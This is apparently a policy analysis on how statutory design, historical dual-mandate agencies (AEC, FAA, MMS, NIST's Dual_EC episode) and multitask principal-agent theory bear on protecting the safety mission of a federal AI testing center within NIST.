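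Within days of the September 2013 disclosures, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. It withdrew its support altogether in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014). VCAT recommended that NIST work more openly, be able to assess and reject the NSA's advice, and ask for changes to any consultation requirement that hindered it. NIST (2015) responded with a report on how it would improve its approach. It had already begun requiring its standards to acknowledge all NSA contributions. Congress has kept the requirement that NIST consult the NSA.

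The NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the review's outside experts could see it, and nobody from the NSA came to the experts' main meeting.

Over 50 validated products included Dual_EC, although experts distrusted it and few systems seem to have relied on it. The greater damage was to NIST's credibility. Foreign governments and companies follow its encryption standards voluntarily, and they have no reason to if they think the standards help the NSA read their messages. A weak standard was also bad for American technology companies, so a focus on competitiveness, if anything, gave NIST a reason to resist one.

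This case may be more relevant to the center than AD-X2 is. The NSA already works with the center on guidance and has a say over classified findings about AI models. An intelligence agency could benefit from knowing about an unfixed flaw in a widely used AI model. There is no evidence that the NSA has asked the center to keep such a flaw quiet. But a bill that required the center to consult the NSA, without stating that the center makes the final technical decision, would repeat an arrangement that has already gone wrong.

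### The Cybersecurity Framework

In February 2013, President Barack Obama issued an executive order directing NIST to lead work on a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. The Senate had blocked a bill on the security of critical infrastructure, which business groups had opposed because they feared mandatory standards. NIST published the framework a year after the order. It is a catalog of practices that an organization can use to find its weak points and decide what to fix first.

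Congress made NIST's role a continuing duty in December 2014 through the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which also set the limit on regulatory use. NIST had built the framework without such a statute, and it was already in use when the act passed.

The framework has since kept its support under presidents of both parties. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017, and NIST issued new versions in 2018 and 2024. The statute may have helped, but the framework also met little opposition because companies had helped to write it and could ignore the parts they disliked.

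It is much less clear whether the framework made anyone safer. The 2014 Act called for reviews by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. GAO's 2018 review, *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, found that no one could say how widely any whole sector used the framework. Two years later, all 12 organizations GAO interviewed were using at least part of it, but so small a sample is weak evidence of use across the whole economy.

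By 2022 the responsible agencies had measured adoption of the framework in three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). They had taken first steps in four others and none in the remaining nine. Officials said this was partly because the framework is voluntary and improvement is hard to measure precisely.

The best figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, which helped 146 water utilities assess their defenses. Their use of the recommended controls rose by about 32 percent. But these utilities had asked for help, so they were probably more motivated than most, and the help may have mattered more than the framework. The figure also measures precautions rather than break-ins. For 11 of the 16 sectors, officials could not identify any improvement.

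Supporters of the center should take the measurement problem seriously, because a law can keep a voluntary program going for years without anyone learning whether it works. The center could at least count some things more directly, such as how many serious flaws its testers reported, how many the developers fixed before release, and how many turned up later in use.

### Statutory duties and outside attention

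AD-X2 is the only one of these cases in which a Secretary openly attacked the work, and no statutory duty protected the tests. Reputation and outside attention saved Astin's job. The construction investigations and the framework rest on statutory duties, but no Secretary seems to have tried to end either, so their survival does not prove that a duty would protect work someone was determined to end.

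Dual_EC shows that not all of NIST's duties are protective. The duty that mattered most in that case let an outside agency influence NIST's work, and NIST lacked enough expertise of its own to challenge it. Outside attention eventually led to a correction, but NIST acted eight years after cryptographers raised the alarm in 2005, and only after a leak that nobody could have counted on. Much of the center's testing is classified, so outsiders are even less likely to notice a problem there.

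Still, the law often gave outsiders a way to step in. Congress had set up the visiting committee that defended Astin, and that committee's successor ran the Dual_EC review. Congress also told GAO to examine the framework, and it requires the construction teams to report in public. These provisions make it harder to hide a finding, or at least easier for outsiders to ask about it, but they don't require NIST to reach a particular finding or to put safety ahead of industry.

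An agency can also have a legal mission without enough money to carry it out. The committee that reviewed the bureau after the AD-X2 affair reported in October 1953, and *The Kelly Committee Report… a summary* (Kelly, Green and colleagues, 1953) appeared with a note on the difficulties of an agency without enough funds for its authorized programs. The center would need funding for enough testers of its own to be able to disagree with the NSA or with a developer.

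The duty to publish seems the most valuable one to copy. If, during the 2026 halt to its assessments, the center had been under a rule like the one for building failures, an order to withhold a finished report beyond 90 days would have broken the law unless an exception applied. One exception in the construction law might have applied, because it requires NIST to withhold information if its director finds that releasing it might jeopardize public safety. A director could easily make that finding about a report on how an AI model breaks into banks, so a similar rule for the center would need to require a public summary even when the details stay secret.

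## Agencies told both to promote an industry and to keep it safe

The federal government has tried to fix three agencies that each had to help an industry and also protect the public from it. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed nuclear power and licensed nuclear plants, and wrote a new law for the licensing half. In 1996 Congress kept the FAA, the aviation regulator, whole but reworded its mandate. In 2010 the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and inspected their rigs, but the drilling laws stayed the same.

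### The Atomic Energy Commission's cooling tests

By the late 1960s, safety staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) worried most about a broken cooling pipe. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so if the cooling water escapes, the core can melt unless an emergency system pumps in more. In October 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a melted core could break through the containment building, which the AEC had treated as the last independent barrier. Protecting the public therefore depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that engineers had barely tested.

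The AEC was building an experimental reactor in Idaho for such tests, but it moved money from that project and other safety research to the fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the breeder "a priority national goal".

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran smaller tests on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a power reactor, whose core is 12 feet long, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But nobody had expected the result, and it cast doubt on the calculations behind existing designs.

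The AEC tried to keep the tests secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It feared that a public debate would slow orders for new plants and weaken support in Congress for the breeder reactor, according to an official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later replaced the AEC as regulator. The AEC decided to issue interim cooling rules before its own task force had finished studying the problem, though these rules could require some plants to run at lower power.

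News of the tests got out anyway, and the AEC agreed to public hearings, which began in early 1972. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's own experts disagreed at the hearings about whether the interim rules were good enough. The final rule made small but important changes. According to the same history, the AEC's regulatory staff imposed many requirements that the industry opposed, so the agency did more than promote the industry.

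The AEC's handling of waste heat is closer to NIST's situation. Power plants discharge warm water, which can harm fish, and in the late 1960s critics wanted the AEC to make nuclear plants limit these discharges. The AEC replied that its 1954 law covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. It also opposed bills to widen its authority unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions, because it feared that cooling equipment would put nuclear power at a competitive disadvantage. An agency can use a narrow reading of its law to avoid a subject that would cost its industry money. Officials at the center could do the same with any danger that Congress has not named.

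The AEC also began to change before its law did. James Schlesinger replaced Seaborg in 1971 and told an industry audience that October not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He had already declined to appeal a court ruling that required the AEC to take environmental reviews seriously. The results were mixed, but Schlesinger had changed the agency's position under the same statute that Seaborg had used to promote the breeder reactor.

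### What the 1974 split changed

Critics compared the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to a fox guarding a henhouse. But Congress split it only after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when President Richard Nixon asked for an agency that could license nuclear plants faster. Some supporters of the new safety agency therefore wanted more reactors.

The U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) has a mixed purpose clause, much like NIST's. Its opening sentence lists a stronger position in international trade alongside public health and safety. But Congress went on to declare that separating licensing from the AEC's other work was in the public interest, and it backed the declaration with operative provisions:

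- Five commissioners, no more than three of them from one party, would run the NRC for five-year terms.
- The president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".
- The NRC would have its own research office, so it would not depend on the promoters' experiments.
- Other federal agencies had to supply research services that the NRC asked for, at its expense, and give it information and access to their facilities.

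Congress put a trade aim and safety work in the same law, and used these provisions to protect the safety work through appointments, research staff and access. This suggests that a trade aim in a purpose clause may not rule out serious safety work.

The NRC opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). According to the agency, promoters could no longer override its safety judgments so easily. However, the 1974 act also transferred the AEC's regulatory staff to the NRC, and they brought their habits with them.

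On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and sharply reduced its flow, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also examined the regulator, which had been independent for four years. In its overview, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the commission reported evidence that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC, which had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Splitting the AEC had plainly not ended that influence, though nobody can say whether an undivided AEC would have done worse.

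### The FAA's mandate after ValuJet

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 made the FAA responsible for aviation's growth as well as its safety. In May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Critics blamed the dual mandate, according to FLYING's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?* Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to give the agency one primary mission, "safety and only safety", according to a Senate speech published by GovInfo.

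Within five months the U.S. Congress passed a section titled "Elimination of dual mandate". It amended the list of aims that the FAA's administrator must consider to be in the public interest:

| Before 1996 | After 1996 |
|---|---|
| No item ranking safety first | "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce" |
| Regulate to promote aviation's "development and safety" | Regulate to promote its safety ("its development and" struck out) |
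| "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" | Encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, "including new aviation technology" |

The new text does less than its title suggests. Congress ranked the two aims but kept both. The FAA still had to encourage and develop aviation, although the senator who quoted Peña said the public would now know that safety was the agency's sole mission. The new heading of a neighboring section even began with the words "Promotion of civil aeronautics".

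It is hard to tell whether the new mandate changed how the FAA behaved. Flying had become far safer before the change and kept getting safer afterward. American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But engines, cockpit warnings and training were improving throughout, so nobody can isolate the effect of the change in the statute's wording.

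The Boeing 737 MAX is the most serious counterexample. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, under a system of delegation much older than the 1996 amendment. In September 2020, after an investigation, the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee called the FAA's oversight grossly insufficient. Its report described cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected.

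A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical of the FAA than some other investigators were. It concluded in January 2020 that the agency had followed its procedures and that delegation was basically sound. The investigators disagreed partly about whether following the procedures was good enough. On either view, putting safety first among the agency's aims had not prevented it from depending closely on the manufacturer.

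Congress had encouraged that dependence. Weeks before the first crash, it passed a law that pressed the FAA to delegate more, and it tightened the rules only in December 2020, after both crashes. The specific instructions about who would do the work probably influenced FAA managers more than the general statement that safety came first. A bill that codified the center and made safety its purpose could likewise achieve little if its other sections left developers in control of the center's tests.

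### The breakup of the Minerals Management Service

Like the center, the MMS was created by an executive order of its department. Interior Secretary James Watt set it up in 1982, and no act of Congress defined its mission as an agency. Its offshore leases brought in billions of dollars each year.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while finishing a well for BP, killing 11 men. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling as writing that the Minerals Management Service, the federal offshore regulator, had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from the beginning. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said the conflict had consistently led to "revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. He also said the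 regulators were outmatched and lacked expertise. Money and training could fix that problem without changing the agency's purposes.

The law professor Peter Jan Honigsberg (2011) argued in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* that the conflict was a cause of the spill. He wrote that the MMS had issued permits in breach of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules that suited them.

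There are reasons not to blame the conflict too much. In testimony to the House Natural Resources Committee, the commission traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. Many people connected the spill to an ethics scandal at the MMS, in which royalty staff in Denver had accepted gifts from oil companies, but the commission's chief counsel looked for a link between such lapses and the blowout and found no evidence of one. The blog Bud's Offshore Energy, which quotes that finding, also disputes the picture of MMS inspectors as ignorant box-tickers. A structural conflict can do harm without corruption, but people can also easily blame one scandal for a disaster that had other causes.

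Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup within a month of the explosion. By October 2011, one office collected the revenue, one bureau handled leasing and another enforced the safety rules. The commission had proposed a new safety agency completely separate from the part of Interior that managed leasing, according to ENR, but both new bureaus answered to the same assistant secretary. Congress did not write the arrangement into law.

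In February 2016 GAO reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had made limited progress on long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement. The bureau still relied on some procedures from before the spill. Separation had removed the duty to raise money, but it did not supply skilled investigators or good procedures. Moving the center to another department would have the same limitation.

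### The nuclear regulator's new mission statement

Congress can also rewrite the purposes of a separate safety agency. President Joe Biden signed the ADVANCE Act on 9 July 2024, and section 501 gave the NRC a year to change its mission statement. The new requirement, quoted in an NRC staff paper, is that licensing and regulation be "efficient" and not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

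The NRC was created to separate nuclear safety regulation from promotion of the industry. Its new mission statement, reproduced by the investment firm Nucleation Capital, still begins with protecting public health and safety, but it describes the means as "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology through efficient licensing.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists said Congress was about to erase 50 years of independent nuclear oversight without meaningful debate, in a bill that also reauthorized programs for firefighters. He compared the danger to lax regulation by the FAA, which he considered burdened by conflicts of interest almost three decades after Congress claimed to have ended its dual mandate. *Congress wants to turn the nuclear regulator into the US industry's cheerleader* (2024), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, conceded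 that the bill's added words sound innocuous, since no one defends unnecessary limits. But it raised concerns about the signal to staff, who would face pressure to shorten safety reviews and inspections.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Considering Nuclear Energy's Benefit to Society* describes the section as a real change to how the NRC should work, and supports the change. Supporters reasonably argue that if a regulator blocks a safe reactor and a utility burns coal instead, people die from the smoke, and an agency that counts only radiation risks would not count those deaths. *Recent Legislation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, emphasizes how much Congress left alone. The NRC kept its five commissioners, its independence and its income from the companies it regulates.

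The act also left the NRC's basic legal test in place. The commission must still find adequate protection of public health and safety before it licenses a reactor, and section 501 required it to stay consistent with that duty. A judge would probably treat the new words as a statement of aims and the licensing test as a binding requirement. Firm duties may therefore protect the center better than a safety purpose would, because Congress changed the NRC's purpose in one short section and could change the center's as easily.

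An agency's legal structure gives it only limited protection from a president. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations and decide on new reactors within 18 months. The next month he removed Commissioner Christopher Hanson. The 1974 act lists the permissible grounds for removal, but Hanson said Trump had given no cause. A director inside the Commerce Department with no fixed term has little protection from a president who is willing to test the safeguards of a bipartisan commission.

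### What carries over to a body that cannot regulate

The AEC, the FAA and the MMS could all prohibit industry activities. When they favored industry too much, they did so by issuing permits or waiving rules, which left records that investigators could later find. The center cannot license a model or fine its developer. If it came to favor the AI industry too much, it would do so by staying silent about bad results or choosing subjects that were unlikely to produce them.

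| Agency | Tie to the industry | Power over companies | How safety work suffered, or could |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEC | Ran its own reactor development program | Licensed plants | Withheld test results, moved research money |
| FAA | Legal duty to encourage aviation | Certified aircraft | Managers overruled experts on the 737 MAX |
| MMS | Collected revenue from leases | Issued drilling permits | Granted exemptions from its rules |
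| The center | Sits in an agency meant to help industry compete | None | Unpublished findings, dangers left untested |

The cooling tests are therefore the most useful precedent, even though the AEC was a regulator. The AEC needed no licensing power to withhold the results or divert the research budget, and the center could do both. The FAA and MMS cases are less useful because they mostly concern permission that an agency should have refused.

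An omission is also harder to discover. People learned about the cooling tests because scientists at several laboratories knew the experiments had taken place. If the center never tests whether models resist correction, no one will have a result to leak.

In the 1996 aviation law, Congress also barred the FAA from disclosing safety information that companies had volunteered, if the FAA's head found that disclosure would discourage them from volunteering it and that withholding it was consistent with the agency's safety duties. The law also ordered the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, to publish accident and safety data regularly. The FAA could therefore keep companies' information confidential while the Board informed the public. The center would have to do both jobs itself, and it could use a rule protecting developers' secrets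 as an excuse to publish very little.

In another respect, the center's conflict is milder. NIST does not sell AI or collect royalties on it, and it has no favorite model to protect as the AEC protected the breeder reactor. Its tie to the industry comes from its 1988 statutory purposes, its place in the Commerce Department, and its need for developers' consent, which none of the three older agencies depended on as much.

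All of this evidence comes from agencies that were investigated because something had gone wrong. Commissions set up after an explosion look for conflicts of interest and usually find some, but nobody sets up a commission to study why an agency with mixed aims has had no disaster. NIST's fire and building research went on for decades without a scandal, so it rarely appears in discussions of dual mandates.

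Measuring how much danger a dual mandate adds would require comparing agencies with and without one, including those that had no accidents, and accounting for how dangerous reactors and deepwater wells are whoever oversees them. The inquiries did not do this. Readers can learn from them how promotion got in the way of safety at a particular agency, but not how likely that is to happen at NIST.

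## What research on agency design predicts

Inquiries into particular disasters cannot show how often two missions in one agency conflict, but economists and political scientists have studied the problem more generally. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom set out the standard model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They asked why employers so often pay a fixed wage when earlier theory recommended paying for results. They answered that most jobs include several tasks, and rewarding the task an employer can measure draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid for test scores, for example, may do less to teach writing and encourage curiosity.

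### The multitask model

A principal (an employer, or Congress) gives work to an agent (an employee, or an agency) and cannot fully observe what the agent does. The agent chooses how much effort *t* to put into each task. That effort is worth B(*t*) to the principal and costs the agent C(*t*). The principal sees only a signal of it:

x = μ(*t*) + ε

Here μ(*t*) is what a perfect measurement would show, and ε is random error with variance σ². The agent receives αx + β, where β is a fixed payment and α is the reward for each unit of measured performance. For a single measured task, the best contract maximizes

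B(*t*) − C(*t*) − ½*r*α²σ²

given that the agent will choose whatever effort is best for the agent. The last term is the cost of making a cautious person's income depend on luck, and *r* is the degree of caution.

Now suppose there are two tasks and the principal cannot measure task 2 at all. If the agent does some of both, the best reward for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

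B₁ and B₂ are the gains from a little more of each task. C₁₂ measures how much harder task 2 becomes when the agent does more of task 1. If C₁₂ is positive, more work on task 1 takes effort away from task 2, so the best reward for task 1 is smaller. It can fall below zero, in which case the principal should discourage task 1, even though it is useful, because it displaces more useful work. If C₁₂ is negative, doing more of one task makes the other easier, and the reward should be larger.

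Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that the best bonus is zero, even for an agent who does not mind risk, if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task and an hour on either task is equally tiring. People will do some work without a bonus, and if no bonus favors one task, they are willing to divide their time as the employer asks.

NIST pays its staff salaries rather than commissions, which is sensible on this theory. But an office can still gain or lose budget, staff and the goodwill of its superiors, so the problem can return for the office as a whole.

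### An office with ten units of effort

A hypothetical office has ten units of effort to spend each year. It spends *s* units on industry services, which its department can count, and *f* units on safety findings, which the department cannot judge. The value to the public is √(*s* × *f*), which is highest, at 5, when the office spends five units on each.

The staff like an even split too, and they lose ½(*f* − 5)² points of job satisfaction when they depart from it. The department gives the office α points of reward for each unit of services. The office therefore maximizes

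α*s* − ½(*f* − 5)², with *s* + *f* = 10

The solution is *s* = 5 + α, up to a maximum of ten, so each extra point of reward moves one unit of effort from safety to services. With a reward of 3, the office spends eight units on services and two on findings, gaining 9 points of reward and losing only 4.5 points of satisfaction. The department's count of services rises by 60 percent, while the value to the public falls from 5 to 4. This happens even though nobody in the example is hostile to safety and the staff would rather do more of it.

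| Arrangement | Reward per service | Services | Findings | Value to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One office, no reward | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One office, moderate reward | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| One office, strong reward | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong reward, plus a report that takes 3 units of real safety work | 5 | 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| Moderate reward, plus a report that takes 1 unit and needs no findings | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3.7 |
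| Two offices with 5 units each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A required safety report can recover much of the lost value if the office cannot write it without doing the work. But if a few pages of general remarks would satisfy the law, the report takes effort without producing additional findings, leaving the public slightly worse off than with no report. A law that orders the center to report on safety would therefore need to name the tests or risks the report must cover.

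A separate safety office does best in the table because its staff cannot move to services, however strongly services are rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly conclude that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and reward the second worker's output less strongly. This separation stops protecting safety work if the department can move money between the two offices. A Secretary who shifts three units toward the office with the better numbers again gets eight units of services and two of findings, so the safety office needs its own budget line as well as its own staff.

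The employer can also take competing tasks away. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit. By the same logic, Congress could protect safety testing at the center by assigning jobs such as assessing international AI competition to another organization.

These predictions depend on the tasks competing for the same effort. Some of the center's work serves both aims. For example, testing whether a model can write cyberattacks helps the developer and yields a safety finding, so rewarding that work would do little harm. Research on loss of control has less commercial demand, so it is much more likely to get less effort.

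Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model of job design simplifies a great deal. It assumes an employer can divide tasks freely, but a factory worker, for instance, can't be responsible for quantity while a colleague is responsible for quality. Their supporting evidence also comes from businesses, which are very different from a government laboratory. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople where they had trouble measuring each person's sales, and managers of fast-food restaurants owned by the chain typically got no bonus, while franchise owners kept most of what they earned.

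### Why secondary goals lose

In *Too Many Things to Do*, the legal scholar Eric Biber (2009) applied the model to federal agencies. He argued that agencies do badly on hard-to-measure goals that conflict with easier-to-measure ones. This can happen even when an agency shares Congress's aims and no industry has captured it. Congress and the president cannot reward an agency as precisely as an employer pays a salesperson, but they can change its budget, hold hostile hearings, block its plans or remove its leaders.

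An agency could avoid the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal. Biber gives several reasons why it often doesn't. Government jobs tend to pay less than private ones, so agencies use a clear mission to attract staff, and people who joined for that mission have little interest in measuring something else. Employees also need achievements to show future employers, so they favor work with visible results. An agency that has pursued one goal for decades also tends to keep pursuing it after Congress adds others.

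His main example is the US Forest Service. In 1897 Congress directed the government to manage the national forests for timber and water. It added recreation, grazing, wildlife and fish to the list in 1960, and in 1976 it required the service to maintain a diversity of plants and animals. Yet the service kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. In a 1990 survey, its own employees said it focused heavily on timber. The following year, congressional auditors found it spent very little on wildlife and often skipped the monitoring it had promised, so it did not know how logging affected many species.

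Timber was easy to count, and the Forest Service judged its field staff partly by whether they met their quotas. In the 1950s, more than 90 percent of its professional staff were foresters, whose training stressed growing and harvesting trees. The service changed mainly in the late 1980s and the 1990s, as it hired people from other fields and faced lawsuits under the Endangered Species Act.

The case shows that new words in a statute can take decades to change an agency, but it does not isolate the effect of measurement. Biber acknowledges that the White House and the congressional committees that controlled the money also pressed the service for more timber, and that timber sales paid for part of its budget. If the committees wanted logging, the service may not have been disobeying Congress.

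Biber's argument supports two predictions about the center. NIST has served industry for far longer than it has tested AI models, so it could be similarly slow to act on a safety duty added to its law. But within the center, safety work came before the tasks related to competition. Its early staff joined what was then called a safety institute, and they should keep looking for dangers out of habit after their official tasks change. The testers' continued work on frontier models after 2025 fits this second prediction.

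NIST also has an unusual advantage over the Forest Service because its job is to develop measurements. A metrologist may see a danger that nobody can yet measure as an interesting problem. But the center's 2025 focus on "demonstrable risks" suggests less interest in such dangers.

### Pressure from Congress and other agencies

Congress can try to correct a neglectful agency, but it rarely acts as one body. DeShazo and Freeman (2003) argue in *The Congressional Competition for Control of Delegated Power* that members of oversight committees compete for influence over agencies, both with each other and with the majority that passed the law. Committee members sometimes use hearings and other tools to defy that majority. For example, appropriations subcommittees, whose members came disproportionately from timber districts, pushed the Forest Service to cut more timber.

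A bill giving the center a safety mission could run into the same difficulty. Members who did not vote for it will also help decide each year how much money the center gets and which questions its director must answer at a hearing. If a committee asked mostly about Chinese competitors, the center's managers would learn to focus on those competitors, even if the statute put safety first.

Congress can also use one agency to put pressure on another. J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman (2005), in *Public Agencies As Lobbyists*, studied this in the licensing of private dams. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which grants the licenses, had long favored electricity generation over protecting fish. In 1986 Congress told it to give wildlife and recreation equal consideration with power. More importantly, the commission had to adopt conditions recommended by federal and state wildlife agencies or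 publish its reasons for refusing. The wildlife agencies had the expertise to notice a bad license and a strong interest in objecting to it, so Congress did not have to monitor every dam itself.

Biber places lobbying by one agency of another at the mild end of a range of oversight. A lobbying agency can only comment and persuade, while some agencies can effectively block another's decisions. The Fish and Wildlife Service comes close to having that power under the Endangered Species Act, which private groups can also enforce in court. Stronger oversight is more likely to change an agency, but it brings delay and lawsuits.

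The center has no obvious equivalent of a wildlife agency. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can press it to take cyberattacks seriously, and the Energy Department can do the same for nuclear weapons. All three would push toward security, and no federal agency is responsible for objecting when the center neglects AI systems that resist correction or cause harm by accident. An agency with its own agenda can also make matters worse, as the NSA did with NIST's random number standard. Congress could instead give the lobbying role to an outside scientific committee and require the center to respond in writing to the committee's recommendations.

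### What the statistics add

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) compared many federal agencies and found that those balancing more programs performed worse. The main difficulty seemed to be having to support and restrain the same people. Staff in such agencies were less sure how their work related to the agency's goals, which helps explain why these agencies were less likely to meet those goals.

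That finding suggests looking at whom the center deals with as well as how many tasks it has. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are its partners, supply the models it needs, and are in a sense NIST's customers, but the center is also supposed to find their failures. It does not restrain them as a regulator would, so the conflict is probably weaker than at an agency that both funds and polices an industry.

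The comparison does not show what caused the poor performance. Congress may give more programs to agencies whose work is already difficult, and those agencies might struggle even with a single mission. The usual remedies have drawbacks. Ranking the goals can lead staff to neglect the lower ones, and according to *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, separating missions within an organization can cause coordination failures.

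*Clarity or collaboration* (2017) examines that second problem with a formal model, prompted partly by the reorganizations after the Gulf oil spill. In the model, confusion about priorities hurts an agency with competing missions. But one agency can still do better than two when the tasks need coordination, and coordination matters most in the same situations where the confusion does the most damage.

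Suppose that splitting the invented office in two takes one unit of effort from each half, because both now need their own computers, lawyers and contacts with developers. Each half has four useful units left, and the value to the public is √(4 × 4) = 4, the same as in the combined office with a moderate reward for services. Splitting is worthwhile only if the reward for services is stronger than that or duplication takes less effort. Nobody has published an estimate of the strength of the reward or the effort lost to duplication for the center.

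Research on companies also gives some reason to keep two goals within one organization. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that firms pursuing efficiency and quality together can find changes that improve both. The center might similarly find a test that companies want to use because it makes their products safer. But customers eventually complain when a firm cuts quality too far, whereas an office that stops looking for a rare danger may get no warning of its mistake for years.

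### Opponents who help design the agency

The multitask model assumes that the principal wants the agency to succeed. The political scientist Terry Moe questioned this in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989). American laws usually need votes from people who dislike them, and those people can demand changes in return. Opponents who cannot block an agency's creation can still ask for restrictions, slow procedures and openings for industry to intervene.

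Moe argued that an agency's supporters also damage it. They know their opponents may win the next election, so they bind the agency with detailed rules that a hostile leader could not easily ignore. The same rules prevent a friendly leader from using good judgment. The agency can end up with a clumsy structure that nobody would have chosen if their only goal had been to make it work.

His historical evidence included the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress created in 1972. The commission generally had to invite outsiders, including industry groups, to develop a safety standard before it could write its own. That gave companies early influence over the rules that would apply to them.

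Moe's account of how bargaining works is persuasive but difficult to test, because almost any limit on an agency can look like sabotage afterward. If a bill for the center barred it from regulating, the clause might come from an opponent who wants to make the center harmless, or from a supporter who fears that developers would stop sharing their models with a regulator. The wording would be the same in both cases, so a reader would need to know who asked for the clause and what they got in exchange.

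### Survival of the body and survival of its mission

People used to think that government agencies almost never died. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. His method missed any agency that began and ended between those dates.

David Lewis corrected for this in "The Politics of Agency Termination" (2002), which found that about 60 percent of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period. Changes in political control were an important cause, since agencies were more likely to be terminated once their opponents took power. The center is young and its political patrons have already changed, so it is among the agencies at greater risk.

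A statute ought to improve the AI safety body's chances of survival, but Lewis's overall figure does not measure by how much, because it combines agencies that Congress created with agencies that the executive created. Even comparing the two groups directly could overstate the benefit, because Congress is more likely to write a law for an agency that already has powerful supporters, and those supporters might have kept the agency alive without one.

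Researchers who study agency termination also have to decide what counts as termination. Those who count organizations would record the center as surviving its 2025 renaming, while those who count missions would record that research on harm to individual rights disappeared from its official tasks that year. The reverse happened to the Minerals Management Service, which ceased to exist while new bureaus carried on its inspections and leasing.

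Writing the body into law protects its existence, but protects its mission only as far as the law describes the work. If the body survived with a changed mission, that could even make things worse for supporters of AI safety, because opponents could answer calls for a new safety agency by telling Congress that the government already had one.

### Predictions for the center

The multitask model and Biber's account predict that a center inside NIST will gradually favor work that industry values and its superiors can count, such as test methods, workshops and comparisons with foreign models. They also predict that adding "safety" to a list of purposes will have little effect by itself. Specific duties should have more, particularly if the center has its own budget line and must publish results that outsiders can check.

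Moe's work gives a reason to be careful with that remedy, because detailed duties can also keep a small staff busy with paperwork, and opponents may willingly add them. A requirement to publish the results of certain tests directs effort toward safety, while a requirement to consult six agencies before publishing mostly slows the work. Congress could easily put both in the same bill and describe the bill as strengthening the center.

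Researchers disagree more openly about whether to separate the center from the rest of NIST. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result on job design supports separation, but *Clarity or collaboration* gives a reason to keep the center close to the measurement scientists and standards staff whose help it needs. A distinct unit inside NIST with protected funding would be a compromise, although the Secretary would still have authority over both the unit and the rest of NIST.

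The predictions about timing also conflict. Lewis's findings imply that leaving the center without a statute is risky while political control changes. The Forest Service example suggests that a poorly chosen mission could last for decades once it is in law, so waiting for better wording has some value. Whether to wait depends on how likely the center is to disappear in the meantime and whether a later Congress would write a better law.

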